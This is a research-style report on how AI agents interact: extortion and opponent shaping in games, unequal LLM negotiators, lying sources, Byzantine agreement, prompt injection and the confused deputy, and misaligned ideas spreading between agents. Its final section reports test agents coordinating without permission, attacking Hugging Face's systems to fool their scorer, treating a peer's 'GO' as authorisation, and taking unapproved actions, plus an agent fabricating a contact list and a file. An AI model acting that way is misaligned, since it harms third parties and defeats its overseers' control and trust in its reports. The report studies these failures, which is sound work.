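When both sides can gain from cooperation, a fixed strategy can be an advantage. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found simple rules that give one player an unfair share of the gains, whatever the other does. The player using the rule, the extorter, needs to remember only the previous round. One such rule, for the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), is as follows.

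| Previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over a long match, this rule enforces the relation

s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1),

where s_X is the extorter's average payoff per round and s_Y is the victim's. Mutual defection pays 1, so the extorter's gain over mutual defection is always three times the victim's. The 3 is called the extortion factor. Setting it to 1 makes the relation fair, and tit-for-tat is one of the rules that result.

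If the victim always cooperates, each round ends either in mutual cooperation or in a defection by the extorter alone. The extorter defects with probability 2/13 after a round of mutual cooperation, and returns to cooperating with probability 7/26 after a round in which it defected. In the long run, there are seven rounds of mutual cooperation for every four of exploitation. Over those eleven rounds, the victim gets 7 × 3 = 21 points and the extorter gets 21 + 4 × 5 = 41. The next table gives the averages per round for this victim and two others.

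| Victim's behaviour | Victim's payoff | Extorter's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A victim that cares only about its own score should therefore cooperate every time, even though it would get 3 points a round with a fair partner. Press and Dyson simulated victims that improved their scores in small steps against an extortion factor of 5. In every run the victim ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 points a round while the extorter scored 3.94. Agents trained by trial and error improve in a broadly similar way. A longer memory would not have helped the victims. The only limit on the extorter is that a very high extortion factor leaves the victim almost nothing to gain by cooperating.

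The victim can refuse to cooperate and accept 1 point a round in the hope that the extorter will relent. This can work if the extorter is still watching and able to respond. If it has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", in Press and Dyson's phrase, the victim loses points by resisting without changing that strategy. KataGo lost because it could not change its strategy, but a fixed strategy helps the extorter, much as committing to go straight helps a driver in Chicken.

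Two extorters do badly against each other because each insists on three times the other's gain. Both demands can be met only if both gains are zero, so each player gets 1. The table of probabilities shows that they end up there because neither ever cooperates again once both have defected in the same round.

Extortion can spread only so far through a population. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) that extorters can break up a population of defectors but then lose out to more cooperative players, unless the population is very small. Stewart and Plotkin found in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) that the most successful strategies are generous ones, which forgive defectors.

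Extorters can persist, however, if they recognise one another and exploit only outsiders, according to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012). Agents built on the same model might be able to do this. Extorters also do better when they and their victims form separate groups, such as sellers and buyers, because extorters then never face each other. When Hilbe and colleagues simulated this case, the group that adapted more slowly ended up with over 90% of the gains. A firm that rarely updates its selling agent might gain the same advantage over buyers' agents that learn from every purchase.

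People also give in to extortion by machines. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When matches were long and people knew they were playing a computer, extorting programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extorting programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

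### Steering an opponent that learns

An extorter benefits from its opponent's learning without having to predict it. Opponent shaping makes the prediction explicit. The method introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) has an agent maximise

V(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where V is the agent's payoff, θ₁ and θ₂ describe the two players' current strategies, and Δθ₂ is the change the opponent is about to make as it learns. The agent chooses θ₁ partly for its effect on that change. This was one of the first general learning methods to discover tit-for-tat, so shaping can lead to cooperation. It also has a blind spot. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant", because they assume that the opponent is a simple learner that isn't trying to shape them in return.

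*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applied the idea to language models. Its agents steered other models towards outcomes that favoured the shaper in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and towards mutual benefit in the stag hunt. They did this through repeated play against opponents that were still learning, without access to those opponents' inner workings.

### How models treated cooperative opponents

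Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, studied language models without any such training by running seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments, in which the models made nearly 32,000 decisions. In most tournaments, two models played alongside ten classic strategies. Each prompt gave the model the payoffs, the history of the match, the chance that the match would end after each round, and an instruction to maximise its score. After each phase, strategies that scored well gained copies at the expense of the rest.

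Small models from three companies competed in the last tournament, where each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round. The table shows how often each model cooperated after a given outcome.

| Model | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the model defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 9% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 47% | 32% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99% | 63% | 65% |

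The last column shows what a model did after taking advantage of a cooperative opponent. Gemini usually defected again, while Claude usually went back to cooperating. The first column suggests a milder description of Gemini than Payne and Alloui-Cros's "strategically ruthless", at least for long matches. All three models almost always kept cooperating as long as neither side had defected. Claude was forgiving but still finished with more copies than GPT-4o mini and almost as many as Gemini.

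The models differed most when each round had a 75% chance of being the last (δ = 0.25), where defection scores higher than cooperation even against the grim trigger. Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 96%. One of GPT-4o mini's explanations mentioned the 75% figure but still recommended cooperating to build trust. By the third phase GPT-4o mini had died out, while Gemini went from 2 of the 24 places to 16. Gemini defected against everyone, so it was not adapting its play to exploit a particular opponent.

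A simple algorithm guessed which of four basic strategies its opponent was using and played the best response. In the 10% tournament with the newer Gemini and GPT models, it grew from 2 places to 7, more than either language model.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and developers have long since replaced the models they tested, but the pattern may still hold in newer ones. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different companies have become more alike in competitive play but still differ in how much they cooperate.

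## What happens when unequal agents negotiate

Nash's rule for dividing a gain assumes that both bargainers are equally skilled. When they aren't, the better one can get more than the rule predicts, without threatening or lying, by asking for more and conceding more slowly. Markets where AI agents negotiate will probably have many such mismatches, because some principals will pay for the best model and others will use the one that came with their phone.

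### Anthropic's staff marketplace

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let Claude models trade their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system, and nobody could step in to correct them.

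Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. One of the all-Opus runs was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in the goods and swapped them. Participants learned which run was real, and how the runs differed, only after completing a survey about all four.

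| Measure | Effect of having Opus rather than Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Opus got better prices, but it did not significantly raise the chance of selling an item or people's satisfaction with their deals. The median item cost $12 and the mean was $20.05, so the two price effects come to about a fifth of the median, or an eighth of the mean.

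The price estimates draw on all 782 deals in the four runs and compare the same item across runs. The agents chose whom to deal with, so the estimates are not quite as reliable as those from a randomised experiment. Anthropic warns that they are too high if Opus was simply better at finding good opportunities. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same person for $38.

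Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. It seems that people with the weaker agent didn't notice the disadvantage, even with all four sets of results in front of them. A difference of a few dollars on an unwanted bike is easy to miss. The fairness ratings are the better evidence, since a 17 to 11 split among so few people is compatible with a real preference for Opus.

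Some participants told their agents to be nice, and others told theirs to drive a hard bargain. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for that. Aggressive buyers, if anything, paid $0.56 more.

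The participants were employees of the company that makes the models, who volunteered to trade cheap goods with colleagues using money the company gave them. Their situation was unlike that of a customer negotiating with a firm that has built its agent to maximise profit.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) simulated agents haggling over cars, electronics and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. When the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. Replacing the buyer with one of three weaker models raised the price by 1–2%, while replacing the seller with one of them lowered it by 7–14%.

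Weak buyers lost less, probably because DeepSeek-R1 gave even strong buyers only a small discount, so weak buyers had little discount to lose. Weak sellers were hurt more than the percentages suggest, because the whole fall in price comes out of profit. A dealer who normally keeps 20% of the price as profit loses about a third of that profit by selling for 7% less.

These figures cover only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, so they leave out deals that a weak agent failed to make. The average price was about $1.4 million, so houses dominate the result. The weaker models, GPT-3.5 and two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, were already dated in 2025.

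### How the weaker agent loses money

Return to the used car, whose seller would accept 4,000 pounds and whose buyer would pay 6,000. Suppose that in every round each side gives up a fixed fraction, c, of the distance between its last offer and its own limit. If the seller opens a pounds above its limit and the buyer opens b pounds below, then after t rounds their offers are

4,000 + a(1 − c)ᵗ and 6,000 − b(1 − c)ᵗ.

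When the offers meet, the seller has gained a(1 − c)ᵗ and the buyer b(1 − c)ᵗ. They therefore share the 2,000 pounds in the ratio a to b, whatever c is. If one side concedes faster than the other, it gets a smaller share than this.

| Seller opens at | Buyer opens at | Seller concedes per round | Buyer concedes per round | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 30% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 30% | 5,333 |
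| 7,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 50% | about 5,360 |

The model leaves out the possibility that a buyer who hears 10,000 walks away. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, measured how often buyers walk away in 15,000 price negotiations between five language models from 2025. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. o3 kept 77% of the available gain when it made a sale, and it lost fewer than one sale in twenty. The selling agent imagined at the start of this report held out for 80% and lost three sales in ten.

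It managed this by conceding 55% of its remaining margin per round after its high opening, more than any other seller. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded 43% and kept nearly as much of the gain (72.6%), but it closed 91.7% of possible deals, the lowest rate among the sellers. Tougher selling therefore went with a few more lost deals in a hundred. Among buyers, however, faster concessions did not go with more deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, kept the smallest share (24.3%) and closed the fewest deals (86.4%). With only five models, the study can't establish which habit caused which result.

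A similar difference in opening offers appeared in Project Deal. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and sold it for $35.

An agent can also lose money by revealing the most it can pay. Zhu and colleagues told their buyers not to disclose the budget unless necessary, but many did so as soon as the seller asked. Some sellers then based their offers on the budget, and the buyers paid more than the retail price. Buyers with large budgets also settled sooner, though their instructions were to get the lowest price. Average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels. Clearer instructions may not help much. In *MAGPIE* (2025), telling agents exactly which facts were private reduced the share they leaked by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

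An agent's offers can reveal its limit even if its messages don't. The buyer in the first row of the table raises its offer by 900 pounds, then by 630. A seller who notices that each raise is 70% of the last can work out that the raises will add up to 3,000, which puts the buyer's limit at exactly 6,000. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) proposes adding randomness to an agent's offers, and reports that this made attempts to infer its budget 43–50% less accurate.

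But language models don't currently make full use of such information. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that they often fail to exploit a limit they know. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain with a simulated opponent whose hidden limit, urgency and attitude followed known probabilities. When they told Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities at each round, it closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of the best possible play. All 13 models did worse when the opponent's messages gave honest clues to its attitude than when they gave few clues. The models tended to concede too much in response to friendly messages.

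The worst losses come from deals that an agent should have refused. Bergemann and colleagues included cases in which the item was worth less to the buyer than to the seller, so any sale would harm at least one of them. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 still sold in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. When o3 played itself, it never sold in such cases. Suppose a seller with a cost of 3,500 pounds accepts 2,800 from a buyer who values the item at 3,000. The buyer gains 200 and the seller loses 700, so greater bargaining skill on one side leaves the two parties worse off by 500 in total.

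### A larger total, less evenly divided

When agents bargain only over price, the joint outcome depends only on whether they make the right deals. The buyer paid the extra $2.68 that Opus earned on a sale. Opus's extra deals may have created value, but they may also have displaced other people's deals. The real run, where everyone had Opus, accounted for slightly less than a quarter of all deals in the four runs, so there is no sign that stronger agents led to more deals overall.

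In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a negotiation in which agents can increase the total profit as well as divide it. A supplier makes a product for $30 a unit and a retailer sells it for $60. The retailer knows whether demand will be around 40 units or around 80, but the supplier doesn't. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The payment only divides their expected joint profit, which depends on the quantity because ordering too few units loses sales and ordering too many wastes stock.

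In the first set of tests, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with a copy of themselves. The table shows how many percentage points of the best possible joint profit they lost, and why.

| Tier | No agreement | Deal at a loss to one side | Poor choice of quantity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Mid-tier | 0.14 | 0.02 | 3.43 | 3.59 |
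| Baseline | 3.19 | 1.65 | 4.13 | 8.98 |

These results come from pairs of equal agents, so they don't show how a weak agent fares against a strong one. They also don't account for delay. Flagship models took 3.25 rounds on average, against 2.75 for baseline models. If payoffs are discounted for each round of delay, using the experiment's discount factors of 0.4 to 0.9, both tiers keep about 65% of the best possible profit and the flagship advantage disappears. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, since a round between two AI agents takes seconds.

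For unequal pairs, they matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, with 240 negotiations for each combination. The table gives average profits per deal.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $777 | $655 | $1,432 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 | $1,504 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 | $1,493 |
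| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $926 | $607 | $1,534 |

Starting from the first row, a buyer that upgrades to GPT-5.2 gains $169, of which $97 comes from the seller and $72 is new profit. A seller that upgrades gains $154, of which $93 comes from the buyer and $61 is new profit. Both upgrades therefore increase total profit, but around three fifths of the upgraded side's gain comes from the other side.

Each side also does better by upgrading, whatever the other does, at least if the better model costs no more to run. Once both have upgraded, joint profit is $102 higher than at the start, but the buyer is $48 worse off, and going back to GPT-5-mini would cost it another $45. The gains in bargaining skill helped the seller more here, whereas Dafoe and colleagues hoped that gains in coercive skill would largely cancel out. The $48 difference is between two averages and could be partly noise, and it comes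 from a single family of models. The differences between the second and third rows are much larger and clearly significant.

### Which agent counts as stronger

The three studies that compare stronger agents with weaker ones define "stronger" differently. Anthropic compared models from the top and bottom of one company's range. Zhu and colleagues called DeepSeek-R1 strong because it had done better than the weak models in the same set of negotiations. Their finding that weak agents get worse deals is therefore partly true by definition, and the informative part is the size of the loss. They avoided this problem in a separate test that compared six Qwen2.5 models by parameter count. The larger models generally got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

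Liang and Xu followed each company's product range but took the baseline model from an older generation, so their tiers differ in age and reasoning ability as well as size. Two of the three baseline models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, do not reason at length before answering, and 36.2% and 20.0% of their deals were loss-making. The third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does reason, and 2.9% of its deals were loss-making. It fell 1.3 points short of the best possible joint profit, compared with 1.8 points for OpenAI's flagship. The contrast between 1.11 and 8.98 points is therefore mostly between recent reasoning models and two older models without that ability.

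Shares can also be very unequal when both agents are flagship models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, as a seller, kept 34% of the joint profit against GPT-5.2 and 21% against Gemini 3 Pro. The principals' instructions mattered even more. Liang and Xu told both agents each side's discount factor, and these factors accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that their design could explain, compared with 8% for capability tier. This is compatible with the weak effect of aggressive instructions in Project Deal, because an instruction to be tough changes only how an agent bargains, while a discount factor that both sides know changes how much each side loses from delay.

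Newer or larger models do not always negotiate better. Against the simulated opponent in Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the available gain, while its successor, Opus 4.7, captured 66%. GPT-5.5 captured 61%, less than the 64% captured by Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model that anyone can download.

Training can also matter more than size. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models as sellers, rewarding them for the value of the contracts they closed. On a scale where 1 is the best contract a seller could get, training raised the score of a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 from 0.525 to 0.601 against buyers it had not met in training. In the same negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.504, so the small model had already matched them before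 training. A shop that trains a small model to sell may therefore get better terms than one that uses a much larger general-purpose model.

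## How false messages and peer influence mislead groups of agents

Besides offers and prices, agents send one another facts, instructions and opinions. An agent that acts on these without checking them is open to manipulation, in which someone changes what it does by sending it false, selective or hostile messages. Agents can also mislead one another unintentionally. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. A Claude Sonnet agent, asked to look up the list, created a suitably named empty file, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

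### A source that lies

Anthropic tested whether its models notice when a source lies to them. In each episode, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision, and nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

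As the bad scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible play. However, the bad scout followed a script, and a scout that told the truth until a decision mattered would be harder to catch.

A listener that wants to know whether a road is open needs 2f + 1 sources if up to f of them may lie. At least f + 1 are then honest, so the majority is right. With only 2f sources, f liars could tie with f honest ones. This works only if all the sources report on the same fact and do so independently. If two scouts repeat what a third told them, the listener has one source. Anthropic's listener had four scouts, but their reports overlapped only in part, so it had to catch the liar where the reports overlapped and then discount the liar's other reports.

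### When the agents must agree among themselves

The problem is harder when several agents must all make the same decision and a liar can tell each of them something different. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, 1982) analysed this case, and engineers still call a party Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all. In the paper's scenario, one party gives an order. All the honest parties must do the same thing, and if the party giving the order is honest, they must do what it ordered. The paper proved that tolerating f liars takes at least 3f + 1 parties in total.

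To see why three parties can't tolerate one liar, suppose A gives an order to B and C, which then tell each other what they heard. B hears "go" from A, but C tells B that A said "stop". Either C is lying and B must follow A's order to go, or A is lying and gave two different orders. B can't tell which, so it has to go in both cases. But if A is the liar, C has heard "stop" from A and "go" from B, so by the same reasoning it has to stop, and the two honest parties do different things.

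Adding a fourth party, D, solves this. If D is the liar, B and C each have two true reports of the order and one false one. If A is the liar, B, C and D honestly share what A told them, so they all have the same three reports and reach the same majority. Larger groups follow the same pattern, because 3f parties can be split into three blocs of f, one of which may be all liars.

| Liars to tolerate | Sources a listener needs | Parties needed for agreement |
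|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |

Lamport and his co-authors also showed that the 3f + 1 requirement disappears if parties can sign their messages, because C can then no longer misreport A's order. Signing takes software agents little computation, but a signature proves only who sent a message, not that the message is true.

These proofs assume that honest parties follow a fixed procedure without error. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) objects that language models' outputs vary, and that the number of faulty members can grow while a group is working. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found that agreement can fail even when every member is honest. The researchers gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and allowed the group 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. A simple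 program could do this in one round by having every agent copy the first. Groups of small Qwen3 models succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs, and groups of sixteen did worse than groups of four.

Groups of eight honest agents did worse when one to four malicious agents were added, mostly because they ran out of time; they rarely settled on a bad number. The malicious agents had to send everyone the same message, so they could not tell different agents different things, which is the ability that makes 3f + 1 necessary. The larger of the two Qwen models did far better than the smaller, so today's leading models might do better still.

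*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for questions with a definite right answer. An earlier method weighted each answer by its sender's reported confidence, which a dishonest agent can overstate. In the new method, each agent scores the other agents' answers itself, discards a few of those it rates below its own, and then revises its answer. Each group of seven had four agents on a stronger model, two on a weaker one, and one adversary that always claimed complete confidence. The table shows average accuracy before and after discussion when every agent could message all the others.

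| Task and agents | Weighting by the sender's confidence | Scoring by the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, stronger agents | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Maths, weaker agents | 23% → 49% | 26% → 34% |
| Common sense, stronger agents | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| Common sense, weaker agents | 72% → 17% | 77% → 80% |

The new method protected the stronger agents, but in maths the weaker ones gained less from discussion than under the old one. An agent that can't solve a problem may also be bad at recognising a correct solution. The new method also takes n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds, so seven agents need 49 calls for three rounds, compared with seven if each answers alone.

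### Hostile instructions in a message

A message can do harm without stating anything false. A language model receives its instructions and its data as a single stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in another agent's message as an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Reid and colleagues describe a version called the confused deputy, in which an agent that lacks permission to do something asks an agent that has it. The second agent complies because models rarely question the instructions they receive. The remedy is to check every sensitive action against what the principal has authorised, whichever agent passed on the request, although this slows delegation.

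The instruction can also come as unfinished work. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 scenarios in areas such as software releases and medical communication, and tested four models on three versions of each. The agent received an ordinary task in the first version and a harmful request in the second. In the third, it received the record of an earlier agent that had accepted the same harmful request and was about to carry it out, followed by the word "Continue".

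The models took the harmful action in 0–5% of the ordinary tasks and in 40–95% of the inherited ones. Each model took it 5 to 45 percentage points more often when it inherited the work than when it received the harmful request directly. An agent that would refuse to start a harmful job may continue one that seems to be under way. Each model ran each scenario only once, so a difference of 5 points represents a single scenario. The inherited records also came from a model altered to be compliant, and records that arise naturally may be less persuasive.

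### Spread from agent to agent

An agent that accepts a bad idea may pass it on. Suppose it contacts d other agents before somebody corrects it, and each of them adopts the idea and starts spreading it with probability q. The average number of new spreaders per spreader, known as the reproduction number, is

R = dq.

If R is below 1, a single spreader leads on average to a total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

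affected agents, including itself. With six contacts and a 15% chance of adoption, R is 0.9 and the average total is 10. Halving the chance of adoption reduces R to 0.45 and the total to 1.8. Halving the number of contacts would do the same.

At a 25% chance of adoption, R is 1.5, so the average number of new spreaders grows by half with each step and reaches about 58 at the tenth. If the six contacts decide independently, about one outbreak in three still dies out by chance. Growth also slows as fewer agents remain to convert. Once a third of the population has adopted the idea, each spreader converts only one new agent on average.

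*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured this pattern in simulated groups whose agents read one another's shared files. Agents infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model, but this number later fell below 1. A few agents caused most of the spread, so screening the files of the most widely read agents could prevent much of it.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread by persuasion. They put six agents to work on a shared coding project and instructed one of them to promote an idea, using wording that another model had refined over many attempts. A love of whales spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which began writing software to translate whale calls. A doctrine of AI supremacy took hold in groups of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 agents, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted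 it. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones.

The researchers then passed ideas along chains of up to ten agents, erasing each agent's conversation between meetings and keeping only its files. Some ideas kept spreading even as their content changed. For example, a message about American dominance turned into one about the Linux software the agents ran on. A monitor that searched for the original wording could miss the changed version.

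A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. But warnings can also make it harder for honest agents to agree. When Berdoz and colleagues told their larger model that malicious agents might be present, its groups agreed in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% without the warning, even though every agent was honest. A warning about ideas that come with a request to pass them on may do less harm than one that casts doubt on every other agent.

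Defences against the spread of misaligned goals through memory involve a similar trade-off. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), agents wrote misaligned goals into memories that later agents inherited. Having a Claude Opus model audit the memories cut the spread from 71% to 34%. Removing memory altogether cut it only to 11%, because some goals then spread through ordinary files. Agents without memory also lose the useful things their predecessors learned.

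### Deference to the majority

Groups can also make the wrong decision when every message is true. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of the first candidate, and each also knows a different point in favour of the second. If the points matter equally, the second candidate is better, with four points to three. But each agent on its own knows three points for the first candidate and only one for the second, so it prefers the first.

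In a second experiment, Anthropic scattered facts in roughly this way across groups of four agents, which discussed the options and then voted. Each model played 400 episodes. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts scored near 100%. Most groups did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing because the evidence they shared pointed to the wrong answer. Human groups have the same trouble, because people either don't mention what only they know or don't press it once a consensus has formed.

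In both of Anthropic's experiments, one agent reports something that the others don't support. In the scout experiment, that agent is often the liar and the listener should ignore it, but in the scattered-facts experiment, it may hold the evidence that should decide the matter. Making agents more suspicious of lone reports would therefore help in the first experiment and hurt in the second, while making them more trusting would do the reverse.

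An agent can tell the two situations apart by considering what the others could know. Scouts that have seen the same route contradict the liar, whereas the other members of a hiring group haven't heard the missing fact. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so better judgement can improve on any fixed level of suspicion. Reputation systems, covered in a later section, would also give a listener each source's track record.

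A group that has settled on a wrong view may keep it even after whoever started it is removed. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a few manipulators could push a population of agents to adopt positions that they rejected when tested alone. The agents kept these positions after the manipulation stopped, because each was still surrounded by others that held the same position.

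Reid and colleagues recommend hiding agents' first answers from one another, varying the order in which they speak, and adding a member whose job is to disagree. Hiding the first answers keeps early speakers from swaying the rest. But in the hiring example, all four agents would start by choosing the wrong candidate, so they would need to pool their facts rather than just vote on their first answers.

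### Copies that make the same choice

Voting works best when members make different mistakes. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they are copies that always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, no better than a single agent. A blind spot shared by ten copies can raise f, the number of faulty agents in the earlier bounds, from 0 to 10 at once.

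Anthropic found that agents built on the same model often make the same choice even with a huge range of options. In one run of its game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could talk to one another, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures. (Sellers' agents that think alike can also settle on the same high price, as the section on cartels describes.)

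Agents in ordinary use will have more varied instructions and histories, so Anthropic expects them to differ more than this, though still less than people would. Mixing models from several companies should also help, but only partly. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of over 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The agents that searched for the imaginary mailing list also came from different companies.

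### Test agents that coordinated without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution, and they hoped to learn how to fool the program that scored them.

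Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some cited their peers as a reason to continue. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes the words "peers doing it" from one agent's reasoning. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it doubted that it should run code on another company's systems. A peer then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent took this as authorisation, although the peer had no authority to give it.

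*Interactive Alignment* (2026) reports that later agents on the board also accepted an early agent's mistaken account of how the test was scored. Many agents already had the answer to their task but thought the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Ideas spread this way more easily on a shared board because one post can reach every reader. With 500 readers, R exceeds 1 if, on average, more than one of them adopts an idea and reposts it.

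The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found coordination on a much smaller scale in its own tests that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not approved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so these numbers are a poor guide to ordinary use.

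It is unclear how much the peers' example mattered. Anderson points out that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so their peers may have given them an excuse for something they were inclined to do anyway. The 90% figure can't resolve this because it counts only agents already active on the board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the incident an outlier and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages from peers. No published experiment has separated the effects of these three factors.

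OpenAI quotes some agents that left the board on ethical grounds, and says that others acted to stop the transfer of private data. But Axios reports that only a handful considered alerting the company and that none did. The evidence has gaps. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. That model had taken part in the incident, so they could not rule out that it misled them. AISI cannot yet say how far Mythos 5 understood that its actions affected real people.

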